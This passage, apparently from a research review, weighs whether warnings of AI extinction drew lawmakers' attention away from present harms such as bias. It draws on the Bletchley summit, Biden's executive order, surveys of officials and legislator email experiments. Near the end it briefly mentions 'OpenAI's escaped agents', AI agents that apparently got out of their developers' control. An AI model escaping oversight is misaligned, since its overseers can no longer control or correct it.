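*How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German research institute CAIS (not the Center for AI Safety), describes a study of parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the Parliament's accounts of AI hardly changed, even after ChatGPT. If the warnings of 2023 had reorganised the Parliament's agenda, the documents should show some change.

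The strongest example of displacement is the Bletchley Park summit. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The EA Forum analysis accepts this as some evidence of crowding out. The organisers said other international and national bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation, but Britain created no body for those harms comparable to its AI Safety Institute. Even here, it isn't clear how much attention present harms lost. Rishi Sunak called the summit because he was worried about the most powerful models, and without that worry he might not have held one.

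The post's main evidence against displacement was President Biden's executive order, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the largest models. Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". The order's protections for people affected by the government's own AI have also outlasted its reporting rule for large models. If the two concerns were competing for space in the order, extinction risk did not crowd out present harms.

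### Whether the alarm helped other kinds of regulation

Fear of extinction might instead have made lawmakers more willing to regulate AI of every kind. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023. Support for regulating AI rose in both parties, but much more among Republicans, a majority of whom favoured it by 2023. Officials in the two surveys also supported policies on privacy, unemployment and fairness, which are closer to the concerns of ethics researchers.

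The second survey began about six weeks after the pause letter, so the letter could have influenced the responses. But it also began six months after ChatGPT's release, and officials who had just seen what a chatbot could do had reason to want rules whether or not they had heard warnings of extinction. Hatz and colleagues do not try to separate the two influences. Hoes and Gilardi's first study slightly supports a spillover, because the extinction headlines also made people think AI more capable of causing present harms, but the effect was weaker in Study 3.

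Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They say people find their own deaths hard to think about, can't see where they fit into the story, and respond more to lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. If so, warnings of extinction contributed little to the public's wish for regulation, at least up to 2025. OpenAI's escaped agents and Jacob Coxon's resignation have since given those warnings far more publicity.

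### What lawmakers' attention to ethics looked like before 2023

Public concern and lawmakers' attention don't always move together, so Hoes and Gilardi's results can only partly reassure ethics researchers. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million public tweets about AI with 1,477 from members of Congress, from 2017 to 2019. When the public talked more about AI in general or its economic effects, Congress tended to follow, but it did not follow when the public talked more about ethics. The famous extinction warnings can't explain this pattern, because they came years later.

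Members did discuss ethics, however, in 413 of their tweets, almost as many as the 417 about innovation. Their interest seems to have come from somewhere other than the public, perhaps from experts and advocates. If those experts lost access to members, ethics researchers could therefore suffer even if voters stayed just as worried.

An existing experiment could be adapted to test whether warnings of extinction draw lawmakers' attention away from present harms. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed about 7,300 state legislators, varying the message at random (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Stories, such as one about a man wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, raised engagement by 30% compared with basic information about the organisation that sent the email. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about economics, but none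 of the messages mentioned extinction. Researchers could send half the legislators a warning about extinction and half a neutral message, then invite all of them to a briefing on discrimination. If fewer of the first half signed up, that would be the first direct evidence of distraction among lawmakers.

The evidence so far supports a narrower claim than either side usually makes. Brief warnings about extinction probably don't make ordinary people care much less about present harms, and money for AI ethics has grown since the warnings became common. No study has established or ruled out that the warnings lead lawmakers as a group to neglect present harms. The warnings could most plausibly displace present harms where agenda space is fixed, as at a summit with four roundtables, or where a federal law on catastrophic risk would override state laws on hiring. In the second case, people would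 lose legal protection from present harms even if nobody had stopped worrying about those harms.
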